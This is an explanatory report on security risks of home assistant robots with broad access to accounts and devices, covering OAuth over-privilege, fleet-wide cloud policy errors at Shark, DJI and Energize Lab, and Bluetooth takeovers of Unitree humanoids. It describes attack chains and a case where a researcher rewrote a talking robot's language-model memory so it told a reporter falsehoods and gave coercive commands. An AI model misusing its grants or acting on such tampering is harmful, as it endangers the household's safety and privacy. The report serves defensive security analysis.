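# Assistant robots with broad access to services: the benefits, the ways a hostile party can exploit that access, and the design choices

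## Assistant robots, the services they use and the terms needed

An assistant robot is a mobile machine in a home that takes requests, acts physically and uses networked services for its users. A service is any account, device or online system that the robot can read from or command, such as a door lock, a calendar or a shop. The household connects services one at a time, and each connection is a grant, which is permission to use one service in a stated way. Each grant lets the robot do something new for the household. Anyone who takes control of the robot also gains its grants, and people with legitimate access to the robot can misuse the grants too.

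Researchers define these robots differently. Hashemi and Hung (2025), in *Comprehensive Guide to Home Robot Security*, define a home robot as an autonomous system that mainly does household chores, with education, entertainment and therapy as possible extras. Their definition doesn't mention outside services, but some of the uses they list, such as medication reminders, home security monitoring and running a smart home, are hard to provide without them. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, prefer the term "generalist robot", meaning an AI system with a body that takes an instruction and sensor readings and changes something in the world. They explain that the body matters for security because an attack on a robot can damage property, injure someone or violate privacy inside the home, while an attack on a chatbot typically produces harmful text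 or images. An attack on an assistant robot can also do harm through the accounts the robot uses.

There is little security research on assistant robots. Hashemi and Hung searched the computer-science literature from 2014 to 2024, called what they found limited and fragmented, and filled the gaps with research on smart homes, general robotics and cyber-physical systems (computer systems that control physical equipment). It is hard to avoid borrowing from other fields because so few general-purpose robots are in use outside the organizations that make them.

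### What is in homes in December 2026

The mobile robots that people own in large numbers are vacuum cleaners. A robot vacuum only just meets the definition above. It takes requests, moves around the rooms and often connects to a phone app and its maker's servers, but it normally has no permission to unlock a door or spend money. A flaw in a robot vacuum is therefore good evidence about the security of cameras, apps and makers' servers, but weak evidence about the security of locks and payment cards.

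General-purpose assistant robots barely exist yet. The best known is NEO, a humanoid 5 feet 6 inches tall from 1X, a company that began in Norway and now has its head office in California. The launch announcement of 28 October 2025, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), set the price at $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later. The subscription carries a six-month commitment, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). 1X claims in *NEO Factory* (2026) that it filled a year's production, 10,000 robots, in five days, but buyers put down only a refundable $200 on its order page, *NEO*.

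1X may have delivered a few NEOs to customers, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. In its factory update of 30 April 2026, the company told buyers that some of them would get a robot that year and others later, and that its employees had priority for the robots then being produced, which they would test at home. The Czech technology site SMARTmania also reports that staff came first, and that buyers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* treats 1X's dates as company plans, not as evidence of widespread deployment. Late in 2026, Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, a Swedish article about the founder's new house, still found no confirmation that deliveries had begun. So a NEO in a home in December 2026 is most likely in a 1X employee's home.

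Other humanoids do enter real homes, in tiny numbers. Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up, cleans homes in San Francisco by invitation, using adapted G1 humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree. Human operators steer the robots in real time through their cameras. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* reports that the company has eight robots, which have worked about 160 hours and done almost 100 cleanings. Figure, another Californian firm, tested its robots in 30 homes where they had received no training. The test covered tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials, while a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Both numbers come from the company. Figure held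 the other training conditions constant, so the difference measures the value of the dataset and not the rate of progress over time.

Hardware prices are falling. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average cost of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. A home robot doesn't need legs. Popa's *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (2026) describes a $7,999 robot that moves on wheels, has no fingers and folds laundry. The shape hardly matters for security, because a wheeled robot with permission to unlock the front door raises the same problem as a walking one.

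A robot does not need its whole body to access services. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 3 November 2026) describes a video from Dar Sleeper, 1X's chief designer, in which a detached NEO head, a factory reject, sits on some books. When someone asks it to pick a film, the television turns on, the Apple TV menus move and *The Lord of the Rings* starts to play. Koetsier adds that Sleeper's colleagues already use such heads to integrate their entire houses. His post does not explain whether the head reached the television over the home network, through an account or by some other route, which is the detail that matters most for security. One clip from the manufacturer is also poor evidence of reliability. Koetsier's guess that the head may prove at least as useful as the hands and feet is plausible, because laundry is still hard for robots. If he is right, households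 will connect services to these robots before the robots are very good at housework.

### The example household

The example household is invented and consists of two adults, an older parent who lives with them, a carer who visits, and a robot. The adults bought the robot and set it up, while the parent and the carer only talk to it. Over the first few weeks, the adults approve eight grants, each for an ordinary reason.

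| Service | Why the household connects it | What the grant permits |
|---|---|---|
| Door lock | Visitors arrive while the adults are at work | Lock and unlock the front door |
| Alarm | It would go off when a visitor walks in | Arm and disarm |
| Indoor cameras | The parent might fall | View live pictures and recordings |
| Calendar | The robot should know who is coming | Read, add and change entries |
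| Email | Bookings and replies arrive there | Read and send messages |
| Shopping account with a saved card | Groceries run out | Place orders and charge the card |
| Heating | The parent's room is cold in the morning | Read and set temperatures |
| Medicine dispenser | The parent forgets pills | Release doses and read the dose record |

The combination is invented, but the uses are close to what makers and researchers describe. Jang and colleagues advertise a robot that opens doors for guests, schedules appointments and keeps grocery lists, and the medicine dispenser is a small extension of the reminders in Hashemi and Hung's catalogue. The robot also has its own cameras and microphones, which the adults never approve separately because they come with the machine.

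### One request, part by part

One of the adults, on the way out to work, says to the robot: "Let the plumber in at three."

The robot uses its sensors first. Its microphones pick up the sentence, and its cameras will later capture images of the plumber. NEO has four microphones that can favour sound from one direction and two wide-angle cameras in its head.

The signal then goes to the on-board computer, which converts speech to text and filters out talk not meant for the robot. NEO carries an Nvidia Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots. 1X says that perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions run on it "without heavy cloud computing".

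The AI model turns the text into a plan. NEO has a large language model for conversation and a separate vision-language model, Redwood, for chores. For the plumber, a workable plan might be to look up the appointment, wait for the doorbell, check the visitor against the booking, disarm the alarm, unlock the door, and then relock the door and rearm the alarm afterwards. Much of this plan is guesswork, because the adult did not name a firm, mention the alarm or say which rooms the plumber may enter. The model fills these gaps from the calendar and a confirmation email.

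Some of that work may happen in the maker's cloud, meaning servers that the manufacturer runs or rents. Many robot models are too large to run fully on the robot, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so the robot depends on remote servers and on the connection to them. NEO does more of the work on the robot itself, but SMARTmania reports that it occasionally sends some sensor data to 1X's servers to finish a task, and that the servers are not supposed to store it. A maker's cloud usually also keeps the customer's account, delivers software updates and carries messages between the robot and the phone. It connects the fleet, which is all the robots of one maker that share software or a cloud service.

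The adult can use the phone app to look in and, in a careful design, to approve what the robot does. For example, a message before three might say that the plumber is due and ask whether the robot should disarm the alarm and open the door. NEO's app covers chore schedules and monitoring. With a virtual-reality headset, the owner can also pilot the robot from anywhere in the world, and 1X's staff can steer it in sessions that the owner books.

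When the bell rings at three, the robot sends one command to the alarm company's system and another to the lock company's. If the proof attached to a command is valid and the command is permitted, the system carries it out, turning off the alarm or unlocking the door. Neither system can see the hallway, so the lock would open even if a burglar, or nobody, were at the door.

Finally, the robot physically opens the door, leads the plumber to the sink, and closes the door behind him when he leaves. By then, it has used four of the eight grants (calendar, email, alarm and lock) to carry out a six-word spoken request, and several companies' computers have each handled only part of the job.

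### Security terms, in the same house

When the lock company's system receives the unlock command, it uses *authentication* to establish who is calling, in this case the family's robot, and *authorisation* to decide what that caller may do, such as unlock the front door. People often confuse the two, but they fail in different ways. Authentication fails if the system accepts a stranger's laptop as the robot. If the real robot unlocks the door at four in the morning because the adults ticked "any time", authentication worked but the authorisation was too broad.

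Authentication and authorisation also apply to people who speak to the robot, and a robot that obeys every voice in the room uses neither. For example, the robot can authenticate the carer by matching their voice, and an authorisation rule can let the carer ask it to open the front door but not to order from the shop.

A *credential* is a secret, such as a password, token or certificate, that a service accepts as proof of the caller's identity. The robot or the maker's cloud stores a credential for each service so that the family doesn't have to type a password every time the robot changes the heating. In the simplest designs, anyone who has a credential can use it. Someone who copies the shopping token to another computer can order from there on the family's card. Better designs tie the credential to one device so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere, but a hostile party who controls that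 device can still use it.

A credential's *scope* is the set of actions and data it permits. One credential for the door lock might allow only locking. Another might allow locking and unlocking, and a third might also let its holder create new entry codes and delete the record of who came in. All three would look the same in the family's app if it showed only "Door lock: connected".

The standard rule for how wide the scope should be is *least privilege*, which gives each component only the permissions its current task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, applied it to computers that many users shared, saying that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the rule also limits deliberate damage.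 For the plumber, the robot needs to read one calendar entry and one email, disarm the alarm once and unlock one door once, at around three o'clock. But it has access to the whole calendar and the whole mailbox, and it can operate the lock and the alarm at any time. The difference is *over-privilege*, permission that the robot holds but its tasks do not need.

Over-privilege does no harm in normal use. It matters once there is a *compromised robot*, one whose actions a hostile party wholly or partly chooses. The *blast radius* is everything that party could read, change or do through one compromised robot or credential. An intruder with a stolen heating credential could do unpleasant but limited harm, such as making the parent's room cold and learning from the temperature schedule when the family is usually out. An intruder who controlled the robot itself would have all eight grants and the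 use of its body inside the house. Blast radius describes how bad a compromise could be, not how likely one is, so a large radius may still be acceptable if the robot is very well protected.

The last term is *insider*, a person or system with legitimate access that uses it against the people who granted it. The carer would be an insider if she had the robot read out the parent's bank letters. So would one of the adults if they used the indoor cameras to follow the other from room to room, or an employee of the maker who browsed pictures from the house out of curiosity. The definition includes systems because the AI model also has legitimate access and could use it against the family. Insiders are hard to stop with the measures described above, because they always pass authentication and often have authorisation too. The adult using the cameras, for example, is an owner of the robot and has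 permission to look.

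## How access is granted and why it exceeds what tasks need

To let the plumber in, the robot relied on two kinds of credential that the family never saw. When the adults linked the calendar, the lock and the other accounts, each outside company issued a token that lets the robot act in the family's name. The maker also installed a certificate at the factory, which the robot uses to exchange messages with the maker's cloud. Both kinds of credential usually allow more than the robot's tasks need. An overly broad token exposes one household's account, while a badly written rule for certificates can expose every robot the maker has sold.

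### Linking an outside account

Most large online services use OAuth 2.0 for this, a standard from 2012 that lets one company's software use an account at another company without learning the password. For the calendar, it works like this:

1. An adult taps "Connect calendar" in the robot's app, which opens a login page on the calendar company's own site. The adult types the password there, so the robot's maker never receives it.
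2. The calendar company shows a consent screen, which names the maker and lists the permissions it wants, such as viewing and changing events. Each permission corresponds to a scope.
3. The adult approves, and the calendar company sends the maker a code that works once.
4. The maker's server sends the code back with a secret that identifies the maker, and receives two tokens in exchange. The *access token* accompanies every later request to the calendar and typically expires within hours. The *refresh token* serves only to obtain new access tokens.
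5. When the access token expires, the server uses the refresh token to get another. The adult plays no part in this and may never think about the calendar link again.

This is much better than giving the maker a password, because the grant covers a stated set of actions and the owner can cancel it without changing anything else. However, it still tends to allow more access than the robot's tasks need.

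Robots get more access than their tasks need partly because makers can request only the scopes a service offers, and services offer few. A typical mail company has one scope for reading mail and another for sending it, but none for reading a single message, such as a plumber's confirmation. A robot looking for one appointment therefore gets access to years of letters from the bank and the doctor. Makers also have a reason to request more than their current features need, because adding a scope later requires another consent screen, which some owners will refuse or never see.

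Grants also last too long. Access tokens expire so that a stolen one soon becomes useless, but refresh tokens undo part of that protection because they can be used to get new access tokens. OAuth lets each service decide how long refresh tokens last, and some work until somebody revokes them, so a quick approval on a consent screen may grant access for several years.

The procedure also doesn't detect when a task is over. The robot can still read the mailbox an hour after the plumber leaves. If the older parent moves out, the robot keeps its access to the medicine dispenser until one of the adults remembers to remove it. A family that returns a rented robot has to disconnect each of the eight services, because wiping the robot doesn't cancel the tokens held in the maker's cloud.

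### Measuring over-privilege

Over-privilege is easiest to measure as a subtraction:

over-privilege = permissions granted − permissions used

The example household connected the calendar so that the robot would know who was coming. That task only requires reading entries, but the grant also lets the robot add and change them. Two of the three permitted actions are therefore over-privilege.

The measured over-privilege depends heavily on how finely one divides the permissions. The lock grant permits locking and unlocking, and the robot does both, so by the same method the grant has zero over-privilege. But it also lets the robot unlock the door at any hour. Suppose four visitors come in a normal week while the adults are out, and each visit requires half an hour in which the robot can unlock the door. The robot then needs permission to unlock for 2 hours a week and has it for all 168. Measured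 in hours, 166/168 (about 99%) of that permission is over-privilege.

The best-known measurement of this kind is in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), by Earlence Fernandes, Jaeyeon Jung and Atul Prakash. They studied SmartThings, Samsung's system for connecting locks, sensors and other household devices, for which outside developers could write small apps. The researchers collected the source code of 499 apps and 132 device handlers, the programs that connect the platform to particular devices. They used static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to compare what each app was allowed to do with what its code could request from a device.

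They found that 55% of the apps had rights to device operations they did not use, because SmartThings bundled commands into coarse "capabilities". An app that locked the door automatically needed the lock capability, which also allowed it to unlock the door. More than 40% of the apps also received capabilities they had not requested, because a user who selected a device for an app gave the app access to everything that device could do. An app that needed only a door lock's battery level could therefore also control the lock. To show the consequences, they built four attacks, which planted a new door code, stole an existing one, switched off the home's vacation mode and set off a false fire alarm.

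Samsung has since replaced that app platform, so the 55% figure applies to a system that no longer exists. The method is also hard to apply to an assistant robot. An app's code limits the commands it can send, so a researcher can list them, but a robot that plans from spoken requests could need any of its services for the next request. A researcher could instead log the permissions that the robot uses over some period, but this can understate or overstate what the robot needs. Permission to open the door for an ambulance might go unused for years and seem unnecessary. A robot that searches the whole mailbox for one email would appear to need access to all of it.

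The best argument for granting wide access is that people want an assistant robot partly for requests nobody foresaw, and a robot that has to stop for a new consent screen each time is less useful. I think this argument deserves real weight in deciding how many services a robot can reach.

It is a much weaker defence of permissions that never expire, because a robot that needs to open the door at four in the morning can request permission then.

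### The certificate between the robot and its maker

The robot also needs to prove its identity to its maker. At the factory, the maker stores a private key in each robot, together with a certificate that ties the matching public key to that unit. When the robot goes online, it identifies itself to the maker's cloud by presenting the certificate and proving that it has the private key, without revealing the key.

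Many home devices exchange messages through a protocol called MQTT. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that messages pass through a central server, the broker, and that devices subscribe to channels called topics. A robot might publish its battery level on one topic and receive commands from the phone app on another. Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose cloud many makers rent, also keeps a "shadow" for each device, a document that stores the device's state and can carry commands to it. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the shadow to a private inbox for each vacuum.

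The authorisation step uses a policy attached to the certificate, which lists the topics that the certificate's holder may read and write. AWS advises in its documentation that a device's policy should generally cover only that device, or very few others. A maker with a million robots can do this with one policy that has a blank where the device's name belongs, which the broker fills in for each connection. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum, the device gives its name when it connects, and AWS uses the certificate to determine which device to check the connection against.

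A careless maker can put a wildcard, a symbol that matches any name, where the blank should be. Every robot can then use every other robot's topics. The mistake is easy to miss because a normal robot uses only its own topics, so it works equally well under either policy and passes any test of whether it can do its job. The maker will find the problem only by testing whether the robot can also reach somebody else's robot.

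A device can also exchange its certificate for short-lived credentials that work with other AWS services. AWS's *Role alias overly permissive* warns that these credentials need narrow permissions too. Their expiry gives little protection by itself, because anyone who holds the certificate can request new ones.

### The Shark vacuums

A security researcher who uses the handle tokay0 found a wildcard of this kind in 2026. He took apart a Shark RV2320EDUS, a robot vacuum from the Massachusetts firm SharkNinja, and got past its weak start-up protections to copy the certificate. The certificate belonged to his vacuum, but its policy covered every device on the same broker, so he could watch messages from other people's vacuums and collect their serial numbers.

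He could also send messages, and some Shark vacuums accept a message that makes them run system commands with full control of their on-board computer. According to The Hacker News, someone with the certificate could use this to watch through a vacuum's camera, drive it around, read its map of the house and take the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum stored unencrypted. The password could let an intruder onto the home network.

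tokay0 tested the attack only on vacuums that he had bought. Using the certificate from the first, he took control of a second model, a Shark IQ Robot Vacuum XL, and pulled live pictures from its camera while it moved. This shows that the attack works between two customers' devices and between two models. It doesn't show that it would have worked on every Shark vacuum.

To estimate the scale, he watched one AWS region, a geographical cluster of Amazon's data centres, for 24 hours. CyberInsider puts the traffic at more than 10.5 million messages. He counted 1,517,605 unique Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) sent a reply suggesting that they accept the commands. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes the replies as answers to a command probe, while The Hacker News says only that he observed devices replying. Either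 way, these devices are only probable targets, seen in one region on one day, and nobody has shown that an attacker took over any of them. tokay0 believes the true number of vulnerable vacuums is higher.

Nobody outside SharkNinja seems to know how many certificates have the bad policy. The IQ XL accepted commands from the first vacuum, but its own certificate had a proper policy and couldn't reach other devices. The Hacker News reports that the IQ XL had much newer firmware, and that tokay0 suspected SharkNinja had corrected new certificates without replacing the old ones. CyberInsider reports that the IQ XL's firmware was older and that the error may have been introduced later. The disagreement matters for working out how SharkNinja made the mistake, but it makes little difference to the risk, because an attacker needs only one bad certificate for each region and can get it by buying a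 vacuum.

tokay0 contacted SharkNinja on 1 March and sent the details on 11 March. By his account, the company acknowledged them the next day, told him on 27 April that it was reviewing the report, and on 3 July promised to send a completion date by 10 July. No date arrived. On 13 July he published his findings in a post called *No Shark is Safe*, keeping back his scripts because the flaw was still open. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the fix to 20 July, which is 131 days after SharkNinja received the details and seven days after the public did.

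The delay is hard to excuse on technical grounds. AWS lets a maker replace a faulty policy for every certificate that uses it, without changing the software on the vacuums. Reissuing the certificates, which tokay0 had recommended in March, takes longer. AWS also sells an auditing service that checks for this type of policy and rates the problem as critical. Owners could protect themselves only by taking the vacuum off Wi-Fi, which also meant losing the app, the schedules and the maps.

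SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". It did not say in its statement whether it had narrowed the policy, reissued the certificates or done both, or whether the vacuums still accept system commands from the cloud. Neither The Hacker News nor Tom's Hardware reports an attack on a customer's vacuum.

### DJI Romo and Energize Lab

A very similar error had become public in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted a security token that, according to Fortune (2026), should have proved that he owned one particular device, but DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

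DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's broker, which had no access controls on individual topics, so any logged-in client could read the traffic of every device. Azdoufal could view live camera feeds and floor plans and listen through the microphones. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) reports that, with the 14-digit serial number of a journalist's Romo, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate map of the house while in another country. Business Standard adds that his access sometimes bypassed the PIN protecting the vacuum's camera. DJI's portable home batteries appeared in the same traffic because they used the same infrastructure.

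Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* recounts that Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI. DJI issued fixes on 8 and 10 February that required no action from owners, but DroneXL reported that at least one other vulnerability was still open on 17 February. Tom's Hardware reports that Azdoufal later collected a $30,000 bounty.

Azdoufal was also the researcher behind The Verge's October 2026 investigation of Energize Lab, a Chinese company that makes small talking robots. According to TechSpot's summary of the findings, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), he could reach 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko robots, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, which draws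 on Azdoufal's own technical report, gives a lower total of about 8.3 million conversations. Neither outlet explains the difference.

In The Verge's own test, a reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript. He then changed the robot's memory and how its language model responded. The robot began to call the reporter Martha, said that a car crash had killed both parents, and kept insisting that the Earth is flat even when challenged. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some of its safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car.

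Azdoufal could do this without touching the robot because its language model runs on the company's servers. Cybernews reports that he could also switch a robot to a different AI model and voice, and that by his account the owner would see no sign of the change. He says an attacker could alter the entire fleet at once. The reporter's robot is good evidence that the method works on a stranger's device, but the claim about the fleet is inferred from how the servers work. Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026) reports that The Verge tried for more than a month to get answers from Energize Lab but got no substantive reply.

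| | Shark | DJI Romo | Energize Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity the researcher needed | Certificate from a vacuum he bought | Token for his own vacuum | None on some systems |
| Robots apparently within reach | 673,816 in one region | About 7,000 | About 68,000 |
| Tested on | His own vacuums | Other owners' data, including a journalist's | Stored conversations and a reporter's robot |
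| Company's response | Fix on 20 July, after a report in March | Fixes on 8 and 10 February, with one flaw open a week later | No substantive reply to The Verge |

### Why one error exposes a fleet

Authentication worked in the Shark case. Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester whom Rogerson quotes, points out that the certificate correctly identified one vacuum, but the cloud failed to confine that vacuum to its own data and commands. DJI's servers likewise failed to restrict a valid token to the device it belonged to. Better passwords or stronger encryption would not have helped in either case, because both researchers had real credentials for devices they owned.

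Energize Lab had failures of both authentication and authorisation. Some of its systems had no authentication, so they couldn't have applied a rule for each owner even if the company had written one. Strangers could read and change other people's data. The company would have had to fix authentication before it could fix authorisation.

These errors spread across whole fleets because the makers centralise access. A broker has a connection to every robot online, and one policy may apply to all their certificates. If that policy contains a wildcard, an attacker doesn't have to break into each robot separately, and anyone who buys a single robot has a credential to start with. In the Shark case, the only remaining barrier was that a certificate from one AWS region did not work in another. DJI's batteries show that access may not even be limited to one product line.

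Centralisation also makes repairs quick. DJI could close the main security hole for all its customers within days, without them installing anything. A flaw in the software of each vacuum would probably have remained for years on robots whose owners never update them. But the shared cloud also makes the maker's rules far more important than any setting an owner can change.

Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is, particularly as one person found two of them. Tests by the security firm IOActive (2026) give some sign that it is more widespread. The firm found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical, in a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. It lists exposure of a whole fleet through access to one device among the recurring patterns. However, the firm tested only three products, so its results are weak evidence about the average robot.

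None of the robots in these cases is known to have been granted access to a door lock. But if the maker of the example household's robot made SharkNinja's mistake, a stranger with the same model could instruct the family's robot to open the front door. The robot would use its own valid credential, so the request would look ordinary to the lock company.

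## Attacks on the robot's own software and radio links

An attacker can also take over the robot directly through its Bluetooth or Wi-Fi radio, without going through the maker's cloud. Research on this goes back to October 2008, when a group at the University of Washington bought three household robots and tried to break into them. Denning, Matuszek and colleagues (2009) described the results in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots*, and knew of almost no earlier work on the subject.

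The Rovio, a $350 webcam on wheels, had no password by default. If the owner set one, it crossed the network unencrypted, and anyone who could reach the robot could still watch its video without the password. The Spykee, a $300 "spy" toy for children, encrypted its remote sessions but didn't check who was at the other end, so researchers were able to put a computer between the user and the toy and collect the login details. The Spykee chimed when somebody logged on, but an attacker could turn its volume down immediately.

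The third robot, the RoboSapien V2, was a toy humanoid with gripping hands and an infrared remote control. The researchers found no meaningful attack that used it alone, because it couldn't send pictures to anyone. Using a hijacked Rovio's camera to see, they steered the RoboSapien to pick up a set of keys and hold them up to the camera. The picture was good enough to copy a key from, though they didn't cut one. They did this only in their lab, with an infrared repeater to relay the commands. The RoboSapien could also grip a door knob, but it was too weak to open the door.

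Denning and colleagues ended their paper with 14 questions for designers. Nine concern the robot and its surroundings, such as how far it can move, what it can sense, who will use it and who else will be in the room. The other five concern harm to privacy, property, physical safety and emotional wellbeing, and whether an attacker could combine the robot with other devices. Denning and colleagues anticipated a thief using a robot to unlock a door and a robot failing to dispense medicine. None of their questions covers accounts at other companies, which the robots they studied did not use. The example household's robot can unlock the front door without any physical strength by sending a command to the lock company.

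### From a radio link to the household's accounts

Suppose an attacker is sitting in a parked car outside the example household. To get from the robot's radio to the family's accounts, the attacker would go through these steps:

1. The attacker gets the robot to accept a message. This requires a radio or network interface that takes commands from strangers, and the attacker has to be within range or already on the home network. The robot could prevent this by demanding proof of identity, with a different secret for each robot, or by switching off its setup radio once setup is over.
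2. The attacker turns that message into full control of the robot's computer, known as *root* access. This usually takes another flaw, such as a program that mistakes part of a message for a command. Checking the input would prevent that mistake, and a program with few privileges would do less damage if it made one.
3. The attacker reads the credentials on the robot. With root access, any ordinary file is readable. A security chip that uses a key without ever releasing it would prevent copying.
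4. The attacker uses the copied credentials from another computer. The service has to accept them from there, and the attacker can do only what their scope permits. Tying each credential to one device would make the copy useless.
5. The attacker moves on to other devices in the home. The robot already has a connection to the home network, but the other devices need flaws of their own, or have to trust anything on that network. A separate network for the robot would block most of this.

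How much the attacker gains in the third step depends on where the maker keeps the tokens. If the calendar and shopping tokens are on the maker's servers, the attacker can't copy them from the robot but can still use its connection to the maker's cloud to request an order or a calendar change. The cloud will identify the request as coming from the right robot. If the robot talks directly to the lock over the home network, it probably has to store the lock's credential itself.

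A security chip protects the robot's keys from theft but does not stop an attacker from misusing the robot. It still helps, because an attacker who has to work through the robot loses access when the family switches it off, while a copied key would keep working.

In IOActive's tests, the third and fourth steps worked on a real product, the lawnmower. Every mower stored the same credentials for the maker's message broker. The testers used them to reach the broker, which still had its default administrator login, and found 267 connected robots, any of which they confirmed they could command. The three products and their apps also contained database passwords and an email login that gave access to thousands of internal support messages. These secrets belonged to the makers, so the tests are weaker evidence about how robots store a family's own tokens.

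### UniPwn

The most detailed evidence about humanoids concerns Unitree's robots. Tau Robotics adapted one of them, the G1, to clean homes in San Francisco. Owners set up these robots by sending them the home Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). On 20 September 2025, *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) showed that a stranger within range could use this setup procedure to get root access. The attack, known as UniPwn, worked on the G1 and H1 humanoids and on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs.

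The attack relied on several design failures. The robots all encrypted their setup messages with the same key, which Makris had already published in July. To authenticate the sender, a robot checked only that the message contained one fixed word. It then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a system command without checking them, and ran that command with root privileges. An attacker could therefore send a command in place of the Wi-Fi name. Giving each robot a different key would have stopped strangers from getting in, and they could not have taken control if the robot had checked the Wi-Fi name.

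Makris and Finisterre published a working attack that could restart a robot or run other commands on it. They warned that it was "wormable", meaning an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. They explained how it would spread but reported no test of this. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists a proof of concept and no observed attacks.

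By the researchers' account, they contacted Unitree on 14 May, and the company created an email address for security reports but declined a demonstration. On 20 July it acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities and said that fixes would "require full system iteration taking quarters or years". It stopped answering soon afterwards. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes a statement from 29 September, nine days after the researchers published their findings, in which Unitree said it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. The July estimate may have covered a full redesign and the September statement only narrower repairs. If both referred to the same work, publicity led Unitree to act within nine days, after about ten weeks of private contact had failed to.

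### The Alias Robotics assessment of the G1

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), published one day before UniPwn, gave the G1 a security rating of B+. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the Spanish robot-security firm Alias Robotics, took a G1 apart, examined its software and recorded its network traffic, but withheld how he first got into the system.

The B+ rating rests largely on the encryption of the robot's configuration files. One layer depends on the hardware of the individual robot, and it withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. Another uses the same key in every G1, and software found that key in less than 0.02 seconds. B+ seems too high for a robot that any stranger within Bluetooth range could take over. Strong encryption of the configuration files did not protect against UniPwn, because the attacker used the setup procedure and didn't need to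 read them.

The finding that attracted more attention was about telemetry, the data a device automatically reports to its maker. The G1 connected to servers in China within five seconds of starting up and sent a status report every 300 seconds. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the user, request for consent or way to opt out. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), he and the UniPwn researchers, Makris and Finisterre, called the robot a "trojan horse" and argued that the transfers violate European data-protection law.

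The evidence for secret reporting is strong, but the evidence that the robot was sending sound or pictures is weak. The captured messages contain battery readings, joint positions, temperatures and the state of the robot's programs, but no audio or video. The robot has microphones, a camera and software that can stream video to a remote server, but these show only that it could send recordings.

The volume of data points the same way. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes:

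187,378 bytes × 8 ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second

That is far too little for continuous video, and about 1/400 of the 1.03 million bits per second he gives for the same connection. The two figures can't both be average rates over the ten minutes. Even if the smaller one is correct, the robot could still send recordings, since the figure covers only one connection for a short time, and the voice assistant had a separate connection.

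Mayoral-Vilches also ran an AI security agent on the robot to see what an intruder could do from there. It found a private key for Unitree's cloud in a file that every program on the robot could read, along with login credentials that he says are the same on all devices. Unitree's message server rejected a connection without credentials. The agent then prepared to connect with the ones it had found, but he reports no successful login, so the test did not show that the credentials would work from elsewhere.

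### UniBLEed

Security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, another Bluetooth takeover of the G1, on 27 August 2026 after about three months of work. It affected the G1 EDU, the research and education version, with firmware up to 1.5.2.

According to Laflamme's write-up, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), the robot still accepted Bluetooth messages without pairing, the step in which two devices agree to trust each other. But the attacker now needed a secret key to change its Wi-Fi settings. The robot gave an encrypted copy of this key to any device that requested it, on the assumption that only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. The cloud decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that the account holder owned the robot. This missing authorisation check, like those in the Shark and DJI cases, cancelled the improvement over a published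 key shared by every robot.

Laflamme could use the key to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He got root access through a buffer overflow, an old type of error in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and overwrites neighbouring memory. He warned that an intruder could then spy through the cameras and microphones or disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds.

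Laflamme also found a route through the local network. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, an attacker on the same network could get root access without logging in, partly because any program on the robot could read one of its keys. So an attacker who hacked a laptop in the example household could use it to get into the robot and, through the robot, reach the front door.

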